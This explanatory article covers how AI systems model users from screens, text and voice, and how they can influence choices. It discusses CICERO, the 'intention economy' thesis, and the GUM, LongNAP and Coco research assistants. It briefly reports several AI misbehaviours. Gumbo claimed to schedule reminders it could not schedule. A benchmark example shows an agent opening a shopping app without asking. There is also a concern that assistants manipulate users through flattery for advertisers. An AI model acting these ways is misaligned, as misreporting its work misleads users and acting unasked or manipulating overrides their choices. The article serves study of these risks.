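# AI systems that model users from text, voice and behaviour, and how they influence choices

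## How an AI system can model a person and influence a choice

Many computer systems keep a user model, which is a stored or computed estimate of a person's traits, state, preferences and likely actions. A music service estimates which songs a listener will finish, a shopping site estimates what a visitor will buy, and a chatbot with a memory feature keeps notes on a user's job, family and plans. User models existed before large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. With LLMs, people now describe themselves to a system in ordinary sentences, including reasons and worries that a record of clicks would never contain, and the system can tailor its wording to each person.

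A company can use a model of a user to complete a task the user requested, to make a sale, or to do both in one conversation. The technology is much the same in all three cases.

### From signal to intervention

In an invented example, Dana, a runner, uses a shopping app with a chat assistant. The app first collects signals. Dana types that her knees hurt after long runs, looks twice at a pair of cushioned shoes, and closes the page when the delivery charge appears. If the app also has her voice, photographs or watch readings, it holds multimodal data, meaning several kinds of data used together. One kind can add information that another lacks. For example, Dana's clicks show interest in the shoes, and her typed complaint supplies a likely reason.

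The app infers a user model from these signals. The model might be a row of labels ("runner, careful about price"), a list of numbers that places Dana close to customers with similar histories, or a paragraph of notes that the language model reads before each reply. Some of it may last only as long as the conversation. All of it is an estimate and could be wrong, for example if Dana was looking at the shoes for her brother.

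The app then forecasts what a particular user will do next from a record of what they have just done, which is called next action prediction. It might estimate a 20% chance that Dana will buy the shoes this week.

The app then selects an intervention, which could be a message, a discount, a different order of search results, or no action. Software scores the options against an objective the operator has chosen, so the operator's interests affect the selection. The same user model can lead to different messages depending on whether the objective is for Dana to buy shoes or for Dana's knees to stop hurting, since the second might favour advice to rest or see a physiotherapist.

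The app records whether Dana buys the shoe, dismisses the message or ignores it. Such behaviour is called implicit feedback, meaning evidence of approval or rejection that the system gets from what people do, without asking them. It takes almost no effort to gather but is hard to interpret. Dana may have dismissed the message because the shoe was wrong or because a bus had just arrived.

Finally, the app updates the user model and the process repeats. After a few rounds, Dana's recorded behaviour is partly a reaction to the app, and the app has little data on how she would respond to messages it never sent.

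Apple's devices offer a modest real example. In its developer guide *Donations and discovery*, Apple asks apps to report ("donate") the actions people take in them, so that the operating system can predict later ones. If someone asks an app for the weather each morning, the system may start to offer it each morning. According to *Donate intents and expand your app's presence*, a third-party record by WWDC Notes of a 2021 Apple session, the system stores each report with the person's context at the time, identifies reports that describe the same action, and looks for patterns on the device itself.

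Meta built a more elaborate system, CICERO, to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory, negotiate in private, and then all move at once, so nobody can hold anyone else to a promise. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how CICERO covers most of the chain. It uses the board and the messages as signals. A planning module predicts what every other player will do, weighing how strong each move is and how often humans make such moves. To write to a given player, CICERO considers the moves that player is likely to make or would benefit from, and picks the one with the highest expected value for itself. A language model then writes a message to match the plan, and filters discard messages that are nonsensical or strategically poor. CICERO recomputes the plan after every message it sends or receives.

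Meta entered CICERO anonymously in 40 online games against people in 2022. CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

### Persuasion, nudges and manipulation

The intervention at the end of the chain can take different forms, and much of the argument about these systems depends on which one is used.

Persuasion is changing someone's belief, attitude or action through communication, including by giving reasons they can inspect and reject. For example, a colleague might say that the 8:10 train usually runs late and suggest the 7:50. The listener can check the train's punctuality record and still decide to take the 8:10.

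A nudge is a change in how or when options appear that makes one choice more likely without removing any option. For example, a canteen nudges its customers towards fruit when it moves the fruit to the front of the counter and keeps selling cake at the back.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person, bypassing their judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it. For example, a letting agent manipulates a tenant by inventing a rival applicant to make them sign sooner. Scholars dispute the exact definition, and some cases are hard to classify, such as a default setting that people keep because they are too tired to change it.

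A system can personalise any of these by fitting the content, timing or tone to what it knows or infers about one person. Knowing that influence is personalised doesn't tell us whether it is honest or whom it serves. A rough distinction between two kinds of system helps in assessing both. A task assistant is judged by how well it completes a task the user has set or would endorse. A decision-shaping system is judged, at least in part, by which option the user ends up choosing.

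### Forecasting a choice and changing it

Predicting a person's choice is different from influencing it. A barista can predict with near certainty what a regular will order, because it is the same coffee every day, without influencing the order. Someone who shouts "look out!" in the street changes what strangers do while knowing nothing about them.

Assistants need to predict what their users intend. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) presents a way to test whether a model responds to a user's purpose or only to the wording of a request. Its argument concerns delegated work such as drafting and coding, where instructions are incomplete, sometimes ambiguous and change over time. An agent that cannot infer the purpose behind them will fail in situations the instructions did not foresee. The same skill would be equally useful to a salesman, but a system that has it may simply be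 a competent assistant, so the skill alone is not evidence that the system steers users' choices.

Evidence of steering requires a comparison with what the person would have done otherwise. Uplift expresses that comparison as a number, the change in the probability of a choice that an intervention causes:

uplift = P(choice | intervention, person) − P(choice | no intervention, person)

P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose an online shop can send a prompt to either of two users.

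| User | Chance of buying without the prompt | Chance of buying with the prompt | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| B | 20% | 35% | 15 points |

A is more likely to buy, but the prompt has more effect on B. With 1,000 people like A, the prompt raises sales from 800 to 820. With 1,000 people like B, it raises them from 200 to 350. If each sale is worth the same and the shop can send only 1,000 prompts, people like B are the better target, because prompting them adds 150 sales rather than 20.

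The shop can easily overestimate the prompt's effect. If it counts every purchase made after a prompt, it gets 820 for the As and 350 for the Bs, but hundreds of those sales would have happened anyway. The error grows if the shop prompts only its likeliest buyers, the As, and compares them with everyone else, the Bs. The prompted As buy 82% of the time and the unprompted Bs 20%, so the prompt appears to add 62 percentage points, but the two groups already differed by 60 points before any prompts were sent.

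Nobody can observe the same person at the same moment with and without a prompt, so one person's uplift is always an estimate. The standard method is to withhold the prompt from some people at random, compare the groups, and then look for the kinds of people among whom the difference is large. An uplift model needs this sort of experiment, or strong assumptions in place of one, whereas a forecasting model can learn from ordinary records.

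Uplift measures how far a choice moved but not what moved it. B's 15 points could come from a useful fact about the product, a well-timed reminder, or a false claim that stock is running out. The seller can still infer from the uplift that B's decision was open. People can be open to influence because they lack information or because they are tired, lonely or short of money. A system that selects for high uplift will find both groups unless its designers prevent it.

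CICERO, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy, shows that a system can be much better at forecasting people's choices than at influencing them. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of its success came from talking. They first ran 180 games in which copies of CICERO played one another, with three of the seven able to send messages. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and the margin of error (−0.5 to 0.9) included zero. By comparison, playing as France, the easiest power, instead of Russia added 2.8.

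The same team then ran two dozen games between CICERO and human players. They had players enter their planned moves before any negotiation, and counted a message as persuasive only if the recipient dropped the earlier plan and made the suggested move. CICERO won nearly every game by relying on good moves and good predictions, but it persuaded people less than human players did. The count only approximates uplift, because a player may abandon a plan for other reasons, including a message from a third player. But it rightly starts from what the person was going to do before the message arrived.

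### The intention economy

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, of the University of Cambridge, have argued that companies may join these steps into a market, in their paper *Beware the Intention Economy* (*Harvard Data Science Review*, 30 December 2024). The title plays on the "attention economy", in which media companies and online platforms gather attention and sell it to advertisers. That idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who observed in 1971 that an abundance of information makes attention scarce.

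The new market would sell "behavioral and psychological data that signals intent", according to Chaudhary and Penn's abstract, which Conversable Economist's *Will AI Bring an Intention Economy?* (2025) reprints. Some of these signals are explicit, as when a person tells a chatbot about a plan, and others are implicit. The plans range from choosing a hotel to choosing a political candidate. Chaudhary and Penn describe a market that begins as a contest among established technology companies that already own the infrastructure and the data. They say it turns previously inaccessible signals into a commodity by combining ever finer sorting of what people say online with highly personalised manipulation through flattery and emotional closeness.

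The University of Cambridge's summary of the paper gives the authors' description of this as the attention economy "plotted in time". The paper uses a trip to the cinema to show how it differs from selling attention. Advertisers today buy people's attention either now, through an automated auction for space on a web page, or in the future, as with next month's billboard. With an LLM, an advertiser could bid for a suggestion in the current conversation ("Have you thought about seeing Spiderman tonight?"). It could also bid for a possible future suggestion, in which the assistant mentions that the user felt overworked and offers to book the ticket they had discussed. The model would combine the bids with the user's vocabulary, politics, age, gender and taste for flattery to make the sale as likely as possible.

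Making a sale "as likely as possible" can mean aiming for the highest chance of a sale or the highest uplift. For a single user, the same wording achieves both, because uplift is measured against the chance of an unprompted purchase, which is the same whichever wording the system picks. The two aims differ when the broker is choosing which users to target. If the advertiser pays for every ticket sold, the broker can earn a good deal by predicting which people, like A, were going to the cinema anyway. If the advertiser pays only for additional tickets, the broker has a reason to find people like B and change their plans.

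The economist who writes Conversable Economist is "only partially persuaded" that AI influence on users' choices differs in kind from the attention economy, and points out that Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* described the engineering of consumers' desires in 1957. Search advertising is another reason for doubt, because advertisers have long bid on declared intentions, such as a search for "flights to Lisbon". Chaudhary and Penn answer that LLMs can reach a higher order of intention. Borrowing a phrase from Williams, they say that the new tools intervene on "what they want to want" as well as on what users want. The more modest part of their thesis seems sound even without that claim. A search engine receives only the finished request, whereas a user may tell a chatbot about the tiredness that later leads to the request, and the chatbot can ask about it and return to the subject the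 next week.

The phrase "intention economy" also has an older, nearly opposite meaning. Doc Searls used it as the title of a 2012 book and returns to it in ProjectVRM's *The Original and the Eventual Intention Economy* (2026). Searls claims that markets work best when customers announce what they want and sellers respond, with no need for surveillance or guesswork. Drawing on Simon Taylor, he argues that AI agents could bring this about because an agent that represents the buyer already knows the buyer's intent, so there is no attention to capture or desire to manufacture. Both versions of the intention economy assume software that knows a person's plans in detail, but they differ over whom the software works for.

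### What the evidence supports

Chaudhary and Penn wrote that the intention economy was "more aspiration than reality" when their paper was published. They cited early signs of it from company statements and published research, but these signs are hard to combine because "intent" means something different in nearly every one.

According to the University of Cambridge summary, a product director at the e-commerce company Shopify spoke in 2023 of chatbots coming in "to explicitly get the user's intent", and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia has talked of using LLMs to work out intention and desire. These remarks are evidence of corporate interest, but they don't establish whether anyone has built such a system.

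The summary also quotes *Data Partnerships*, a 2023 appeal in which OpenAI sought data expressing "human intention", but replaces the parenthesis after those words with an ellipsis. The omitted parenthesis explains the phrase as "long-form writing or conversations rather than disconnected snippets". OpenAI wanted large collections of text, images, audio and video for training models, and said it was not seeking sensitive or personal information. Training on such material may well make a model better at understanding what people want, but the appeal is weak evidence that OpenAI planned to trade in particular users' intentions.

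Apple's App Intents framework is a working product, so it is evidence of a narrow capability. In Apple's *App Intents*, an "intent" is an action that an app can perform, such as opening an item or playing a song. Developers can mark actions that the system may suggest, and the system then predicts when they will be relevant. *App Intents* lists the framework as available from iOS 16, and Apple was presenting it to developers in 2022, although the Cambridge summary presents it as a 2024 development. Because the framework predates ChatGPT, it is poor evidence of a change brought about by LLMs.

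At a 2026 session for developers, Apple used the example of a music app with a brand-new running playlist and asked how its makers could get the playlist into the suggestions that appear when someone sets up a workout. Such a suggestion can start from a developer's wish for an audience rather than from the user's habits. Apple's developer guides don't mention developers paying for this placement.

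Meta's two projects are both research, and both are relevant to what AI systems can do. For *Intentonomy*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2020) collected 14,455 photographs from the stock-photo site Unsplash and labelled each with one or more of 28 motives, such as "in love" or "health". Crowd workers judged the training pictures and a single expert judged the test set. The team then trained software to recognise the motives and scored it by macro F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both wrong and missed labels and gives each category equal weight. Random guessing scored 6.94, and a model given only the pictures scored 28.88. Adding hashtags from similar-looking Instagram posts raised the score to 30.32, a small gain from combining text with images, and a change to the training method raised it to 31.12. The full system scored only 16.5 on the ten hardest categories.

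These scores date from 2020 and are weak evidence of what current models can do, though *Multi-Grained Compositional Visual Clue Learning for Image Intent Recognition* (2025) still uses *Intentonomy* as a test. A larger limit is that the labels record the motive a viewer perceived. Nobody asked the photographers what they had intended or checked what they did next. The work is therefore about how other people interpret pictures, which is quite different from forecasting a purchase. Its stated uses are finding harmful posts and reducing misinformation.

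CICERO is the strongest example on the list. It infers what particular people are about to do, partly from conversation, and writes messages to suit its own plans, which is close to what Chaudhary and Penn fear. But Diplomacy is a favourable setting, because the rules define the legal moves, everyone knows in advance what each player wants, and all the players expect the others to try to influence them. A shop, by contrast, has to find out what Dana wants before it can predict what she will do. The weak persuasion that Wongkamjan and colleagues measured is little reassurance, since CICERO's language model had 2.7 billion parameters and dates from 2022, and chatbots have improved a lot since.

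The market for inferred intentions is still a prediction. None of these examples shows an advertiser bidding for a plan that a chatbot has inferred, and none measures whether a message changed what someone bought or how they voted. The warnings about elections and a free press depend on both the bidding and the influence being real. Part of the prediction has since moved closer, as Meta now uses people's conversations with its AI to select advertising and OpenAI shows advertisements in ChatGPT. Confirming the rest would take a documented sale of an inferred intention and a randomised comparison showing that the buyer's message changed people's choices.

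## Assistants that watch the screen and predict the next action

Apple's suggestions depend on what app makers report to the operating system. An assistant that watches the screen doesn't need those reports, because it can read the emails, bank balances and half-written replies displayed there. Three research systems from 2025 and 2026, all with authors at Stanford University, show how such an assistant can work. General User Models turns screenshots into written statements about a person, LongNAP forecasts the person's next actions, and Coco uses the person's reactions to adjust when it offers help.

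### Turning screenshots into statements about a person

Most user models cover a single activity, so a music service's model of someone's taste can't help them plan a house move. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a model meant to cover everything a person does on a computer. This General User Model, or GUM, is a list of plain English statements about the user, each with a confidence score based on the evidence for it. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the list might include a statement that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, with a confidence of 1.0, and another that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence of only 0.4 because nothing on the screen mentions a suit.

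Software takes a screenshot when the user clicks or types. A vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, transcribes what changed. A second language model then performs three steps called Propose, Retrieve and Revise.

In the Propose step, the model first explains what the activity might reveal, then writes a statement about the user, a confidence score from 1 to 10, and a rating of how soon the statement will go out of date. For example, a statement that someone is eating ice cream goes out of date much sooner than a statement that they are a PhD student, which stays true for years.

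The Retrieve step searches the existing list for statements on the same subject, favouring recent ones, and sorts them as identical, similar or unrelated. The Revise step rewrites the similar ones to fit the new evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the list included a statement that the user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. The user then sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised statement was that the user "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. Contrary evidence can lower a score in the same way. A statement whose score falls to zero stays in the list but no longer comes up in ordinary searches.

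Before any of this, an Audit step filters out what the user would not expect the system to record. It draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of its setting. The language model answers questions about what data the user is disclosing, whom it concerns and who would receive it, using the existing statements to judge what is usual for this user. In the paper's example, a professor who discusses money only with his spouse types a banking password, and the Audit step blocks it. The vision-language model has already read the screen by then, so the step limits what goes into the user model but not what the software captures.

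Shaikh and colleagues tested the statements on 18 people, most of them from a university, who each fed their latest 200 emails into a GUM. Each person marked ten of its statements, and ten from each of two cut-down versions, as accurate or not. On average, they judged 76.15% of the full system's statements accurate, including all of those with the top confidence score. The cut-down versions scored 74.41% and 73.28%, and the differences are well within the margins of error.

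The full system's main advantage was in its confidence scores. If these are well calibrated, about 70% of the statements with a confidence of 0.7 are true. The team measured calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a statement's confidence and its truth, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false, so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17. The version without the Retrieve step scored 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 0.5.

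Accuracy alone is fairly easy to achieve. One correct statement was that a participant "is aware of the risks associated with investing", which is true of many people. Other statements were more personal, and one participant said it "feels kind of weird" to see something like that in writing.

The participants also flagged 7 of the 180 statements from the full system as violations of their privacy. One person was surprised to see friends' names. Another person's GUM inferred a false interest from a phishing email and gave it a fairly high confidence rating. An advertiser or a fraudster could therefore alter someone's user model just by sending them a message.

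### From statements to suggestions

The same team built an assistant called Gumbo on top of the GUM. Each new statement prompts the language model to write five suggestions, such as finding a cheap suit rental near the wedding. Gumbo then estimates whether each one is worth an interruption. Let *p* be the chance that the user would value the suggestion, *B* the benefit if they do, *C*₁ the cost of a needless interruption and *C*₂ the cost of withholding something useful. Gumbo interrupts when

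*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*₁ > −*pC*₂

which is the same as

*p* > *C*₁ / (*B* + *C*₁ + *C*₂)

For example, if the benefit is 5, the harm from interrupting is 4 and the harm from withholding is 1, Gumbo needs a chance above 4/10, or 40%. If the user is rushing to meet a deadline and the harm from interrupting rises to 14, the threshold becomes 14/20, or 70%. The rule comes from earlier work by Eric Horvitz, who also co-wrote the Gumbo paper. It was once hard to apply because someone had to supply the benefits and harms. Gumbo gets all four numbers, including the chance, by prompting a language model. It still made too many suggestions, so the team added a limit of one per minute.

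Five people ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days. It watched silently for the first day and made suggestions for the other four. Participants judged 79% of a sample of its statements accurate, but its confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.28, no better than assigning 0.5 to every statement. They rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. The best suggestions drew on many sources. One participant got a moving plan that took account of the budget, the roommate and the move-in date, although half the conversation with the roommate was not in English. Another 21% had the right idea but failed in execution. In one case, Gumbo reported that it had scheduled reminders, which it had no way to do.

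Two of the five participants wanted to keep the system afterwards. But all five were acquaintances of the authors or acquaintances of acquaintances, and one said they would never have installed it without knowing and trusting the researcher. Two participants sometimes forgot it was running.

### Forecasting the next two minutes

A GUM describes a person but doesn't forecast what they will do. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, took up that task with a system called LongNAP, short for "long-context next action predictor". They write each event as

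*e*ₜ = (*a*ₜ, *I*ₜ)

where *a*ₜ is a short description of an action at time *t*, such as "snoozes alarm", and *I*ₜ is an optional screenshot. The model receives the latest 16 events and has to predict the next 8:

(*e*ₜ₋₁₅, …, *e*ₜ) → (*ê*ₜ₊₁, …, *ê*ₜ₊₈)

The hats mark predictions. An event in the team's data covers about 15 seconds, so the model uses roughly the last four minutes to predict the next two. It writes the prediction in ordinary words instead of choosing from a list of possible actions.

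The data came from an earlier Stanford project that had collected screenshots from people's phones. Shaikh and colleagues chose 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day for a month, which gave them 1.9 million screenshots covering about 1,800 hours of use. That was too much to label by hand, so the team built NAPsack, a tool that drops redundant screenshots and sends the rest in short batches to a vision-language model, which writes a caption for each action. This produced about 360,000 captions.

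LongNAP makes each prediction in two phases. In the first, called reasoning to retrieve, the model writes a brief note on what seems to be happening and uses it to search its earlier notes about the same person. If a researcher has just opened harsh reviews of a paper, the model might note only that the user may revise the paper. Its search might then find earlier notes that this person puts off writing, likes the messaging app Slack and tends to divide work among colleagues.

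In the second phase, called reasoning to predict, the model uses that history to rewrite its note and list the user's likely next actions. It might now predict that the researcher will look through the experiment results, open Slack and send the co-authors a list of tasks.

LongNAP learns by comparing its forecasts with what the user does next, so the user doesn't have to rate or label anything. It makes four attempts at each forecast, and a separate language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scores each attempt from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the recorded actions. Training then makes LongNAP more likely to write the kinds of notes and run the kinds of searches that led to the better attempts, and the best note goes into memory.

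The team trained a separate model for each person on two weeks of data, used the third week to check progress and tested on the fourth. The table gives the average scores for LongNAP, which is built on the small open model Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, and for some alternatives.

| Method | Average similarity to what the person did |
|---|---|
| Qwen with a prompt only | 0.18 |
| Qwen trained to imitate the person's past actions | 0.21 |
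| Gemini 3.0 Flash with relevant past actions in the prompt | 0.27 |
| LongNAP | 0.38 |

Shaikh and colleagues consider a forecast mostly correct at a score of 0.5, though details or the order of actions may differ. For example, a forecast that someone would open a dashboard of experiments and adjust a chart scored 0.6 when the person opened the dashboard, clicked on a different chart and then switched to another program. By this standard, 17.1% of LongNAP's forecasts were well aligned with what people did next. A score of 0.38 therefore doesn't mean that 38% of the forecasts were right.

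The team also drew 20 forecasts for each moment and used their agreement to measure confidence. Among the most confident tenth, 25.9% were well aligned. That is a notable result for an open-ended task with thousands of possible answers, but about three in four of these forecasts still missed. An assistant could use such forecasts to prepare something in the background, though acting on them without asking would be rash. The team has nevertheless released a simple demonstration, SleepWalk, that passes LongNAP's predictions to an agent that operates the computer.

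Some people were much easier to predict than others. One of the two highest scores, 0.46, was for someone who used their phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. Gemini scored 0.42 for the same person without individual training.

Individual data mattered a great deal for most of the others. One model trained on ten people and tested on five new ones beat the best alternative by only 13%, with an average score of about 0.26. Models trained on those same five people averaged 0.38.

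### How far to trust the scores

Gemini 3.0 Flash graded LongNAP both during training and in the final test, so some of LongNAP's lead could come from producing the kind of answer that Gemini scores highly. Two of the authors also compared pairs of forecasts themselves. They preferred LongNAP's forecast in 79% of the comparisons that included it, against 58.5% for the best version of Gemini. This supports the ranking of the methods, but it doesn't show how close the forecasts came to what people did.

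The record of what people did is also imperfect, because a model wrote it. On three ten-minute recordings of computer use, NAPsack's captions scored 0.70 for similarity to human-written captions when it had clicks and keystrokes as well as screenshots, and 0.60 with screenshots alone, which were all the phone data had. As a rough comparison, forecasts of what people would do next scored 0.38.

The phone records date from March and April 2021, during the pandemic and before ChatGPT existed. People now give chatbots some tasks they used to do tap by tap, which the data doesn't capture. The sample is also small, with only twenty people who use their phones every day. But the method could probably do better than these scores suggest, because the team ran short of money while the models were still improving.

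Newer work tries to predict whole tasks. *Act2Intention* (2026) describes a phone agent that predicts the user's next task from their earlier tasks, a profile and the time of day. The agent does this in the background while the phone sleeps, then shows the user the prediction to confirm when the phone wakes. A predicted task is closer to what an assistant needs than a list of taps, but real activity doesn't divide neatly into tasks. *PIRA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for inferring intentions from a stream of screenshots, deliberately includes aimless browsing and people switching between several tasks.

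Predicting a user's next action perfectly would not settle whether the assistant should help with it. Shaikh and colleagues point out that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want software that helps them procrastinate.

### Learning when to interrupt

An assistant that acts without a request can fail to help when it should, or act when it shouldn't. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test for phone agents, calls the first false passivity and the second unwarranted intervention, and has a separate category for agents that continue after the user has said no. In one example of unwarranted intervention, an agent wrongly inferred that the user wanted to shop, opened a shopping app and started to navigate it without asking.

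Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, built a desktop assistant, Coco, that learns each user's preferred timing. Its Observer processes a few seconds of screen activity at a time and outputs a short note on what the user is doing, a guess at their immediate goal, a reason, and a yes or no on whether to offer help. If the answer is yes, the Execution Agent prepares the help, and a small pop-up shows a one-line description with a button marked "Help me with this". The user sees the full suggestion only after clicking.

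Coco's memory builds on the GUM. Coco saves the Observer's notes and periodically turns them into broader statements about the user, each linked to the notes that support it. The Observer uses the most recent notes and the most relevant statements to make its next decision. The Execution Agent can search the same memory for details.

Coco learns when to intervene from implicit feedback. It counts a click on the button as approval and a dismissed pop-up as rejection. A pop-up that disappears without a response also counts as rejection, even if the user didn't see it.

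With only these signals, Coco would gradually learn to stay silent, because users never reject silence. So a model on the user's machine searches the record for signs that the user needed help, such as repeating the same operation, getting stuck or turning to a chatbot. If Coco had stayed silent shortly before, the model labels the silence a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that these signs show only that the user may have needed help.

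Coco then uses the corrected decisions to change the Observer, either by adjusting a small set of added model weights or by editing a list of written rules in the Observer's instructions. When one of the authors used Coco for a week, the rules became more specific. By day 2, a visible "TODO" counted as a sign that help might be welcome. By day 5, the rule was to help when the author was filling in the "TODO" and to stay silent when the author was only scrolling through the document.

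### What Coco's scores mean

The team scored Coco by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of Coco's offers that the user wanted, and recall is the share of the user's needs that Coco met with an offer. F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Suppose Coco makes five offers of help in a day, the user welcomes one, and Coco misses four other moments when the user wanted help. Precision, the share of offers that were welcome, is 1/5. Recall, the share of needs that Coco met, is also 1/5, so F1 is 0.2. If Coco later makes ten offers, of which the user welcomes five, and misses four needs, precision is 0.5, recall is 5/9 and F1 is about 0.53. Macro F1 is the average of all users' F1 scores, weighted equally.

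To avoid publishing real people's screens, the team built a synthetic benchmark called OSWorld-Persona. They took recordings of 108 long computer tasks from an existing dataset and wrote descriptions of four imaginary users. A language model then judged, at thousands of points in the recordings, whether a given user would want help, and people checked the cases where the answer was yes. The three models tested as the Observer had macro F1 scores between 0.12 and 0.19 before adaptation, and between 0.35 and 0.48 with the best adaptation method for each model.

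Results differ widely between the imaginary users, which the average doesn't show. The table shows the results for the best combination, in which the model Qwen-3.5-9B learned written rules. The last column gives the F1 that an assistant would get by offering help at every opportunity, calculated from the benchmark's label counts.

| Imaginary user | Test moments when they want help | F1 before adaptation | F1 after adaptation | F1 if always offering |
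|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over whole sub-tasks | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Automates repetitive work | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Wants occasional drafts to edit | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Prefers to learn, with guidance | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the two users who want a lot of help, and an assistant that constantly offered help would have an average F1 almost as high as Coco's. Such an assistant would be unbearable, but F1 only partly reflects this because it gives no credit for correctly staying silent. Accuracy does, and averaged over the four users, Coco made the right decision 78% of the time, compared with 35% for constant offers. Coco therefore learned something useful about timing, but the rise in F1 from 0.19 to 0.48 overstates how much, because the unadapted model rarely offered help.

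One comparison in the benchmark favours learning from people's reactions over asking them to describe themselves. The same model reached a macro F1 of only 0.39 when given the full description of each imaginary user and no other training.

Ten people then used Coco for a week in their ordinary work, and macro F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The researchers could not see the participants' screens, so they estimated the score from three counts. A thumbs-up counted as a welcome offer, a thumbs-down or an unopened pop-up as an unwanted one, and a request for help while Coco was silent as a missed need. On the first day, six of the ten people scored zero because Coco had made no suggestion they found helpful, but all six later received helpful ones.

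The result is encouraging for real use, though the counts are rough. People often want help without asking for it, so the count of missed needs is probably too low. None of the three counts includes suggestions that someone opened but didn't rate. All ten people used the version that adapts, so there was no comparison group to measure how much the score would have risen just because people got used to Coco.

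### Whether the assistance changed what people chose

None of the three projects measured whether its system changed users' choices. The GUM study tested whether the system's statements were accurate and its suggestions were good. The 20 phone users never saw LongNAP's forecasts, which were made years after the behaviour they describe. The Coco study counted users' reactions to offers. Measuring this effect would have required comparing the results with people or moments that got no suggestion.

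Still, there are anecdotes of Gumbo influencing what its users did. One user had put off listening to a podcast recommended by an academic adviser. Gumbo wrote an outline connecting the podcast to the user's research. The user called the connections "total garbage", but finally listened to the podcast and then worked for hours. Another user watched new video-game streamers that Gumbo had found by noting which characters the user paused on and replayed. Either might have happened anyway, and the podcast was already at the top of a to-do list.

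In a harder-to-interpret example from the Coco study, Coco suggested quiz questions to a participant who was learning new material. She liked the idea and kept using it. Coco then adapted to her new habit, and its offers fitted her better over the following days. A rising F1 can't separate her change from Coco's, because agreement improves when either the person or the assistant adjusts to the other.

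Coco's design would make an experiment fairly easy. When the Observer outputs a yes, the software could withhold a random tenth of the offers and record whether the person did the task anyway. The experiment would also need to measure more than acceptance, since people accept some help that does them no good. Shao and colleagues call for evaluations of learning, agency and lasting benefit. Coco's reward is at least the user's reaction to an offer of help, but a company could run the same loop with sales as the reward.

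### What stays on the device

A system that reads the whole screen collects far more than a shopping site does, and all three teams recommend keeping the processing close to the user. Coco goes furthest in this. In the week-long study, the Observer ran on a single consumer graphics card and averaged about 2.8 seconds per decision when the team timed it on one person's real use. Coco saves time by skipping screenshots that hardly differ from the last one, and it learns while the user is idle. The participants' screenshots, notes and learned rules stayed on their devices, and the researchers received only counts of reactions.

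This stops an AI company from building an archive of everyone's screens, but some information can still get out. Coco's Execution Agent relies on larger models in the cloud and may send them whatever it has retrieved from memory. A retrieved statement can reveal more than the screenshots behind it. Gumbo, for instance, inferred that one participant "is unhappy with their job", which may not have been apparent from any single screenshot.

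Local processing also does not protect the other people whose messages appear on the screen, and it does little to protect the user from someone who controls the computer, such as an employer or an abusive partner. Shao and colleagues warn that the same software could be used for surveillance, and say that any deployment should require informed consent that the user can withdraw.

The researchers on the two earlier projects favour local processing, but neither team did all of it on users' own devices. The GUM and Gumbo studies ran their models on servers that the researchers controlled. The LongNAP team labelled the phone data with Google's Gemini, through a service that their university had approved for sensitive records. Both teams expect cheaper models to make fully local versions possible. In the 2025 paper, Shaikh and colleagues cite persuasion, advertising and surveillance as reasons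 to keep a GUM on the user's own machine. This limits who can read the user model, but the user still has to trust whoever designed the suggestions.

OpenAI has since divided the work differently in Computer History, an optional feature of ChatGPT for Mac that replaced an earlier version called Chronicle on 13 August 2026 (Hall, 2026, *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*). Computer History records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps (杨, 2026, *Mac 版 ChatGPT 新增 Computer History AI 功能*), whereas Chronicle took screenshots. The Mac stores these events for up to 48 hours. OpenAI's servers turn them into written memories, which stay on the Mac until the user deletes them.

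The feature can answer questions such as which document the user was editing before lunch. Ben (2026), in *ChatGPT kann sich künftig merken, was ihr am Mac macht*, writes that it can also spot repeated routines and offer to automate them, which makes it similar to the research assistants. Local storage protects the user less here than in Coco's case, because the record of activity passes through the company's servers before it becomes a memory. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, reports that the local memory files are unencrypted, which could let other software on the same Mac read them.

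## Reading a user's state from voice and other signals

Unlike a screenshot of a typed message, a recording of someone saying "I'm fine" includes the speaker's pitch, loudness, pace and pauses. A system can use these to estimate whether the person really is fine. An assistant can add this estimate to a user model, alongside what it has learned from the screen, and adjust its reply.

### From sound to an estimate

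The older method measures preselected qualities of the sound. Software cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures the pitch and loudness of each, and calculates the average pitch, the pitch range, the number of syllables per second and the share of time spent in silence. A classifier trained on recordings that people have labelled with emotions turns these numbers into a probability for each emotion. The same procedure can estimate a speaker's age or health if the recordings are labelled with ages or medical diagnoses. The measurements are ambiguous, because sadness, tiredness, old age, illness or a task such as reading out a serial number can each make a voice slow and quiet, with long pauses.

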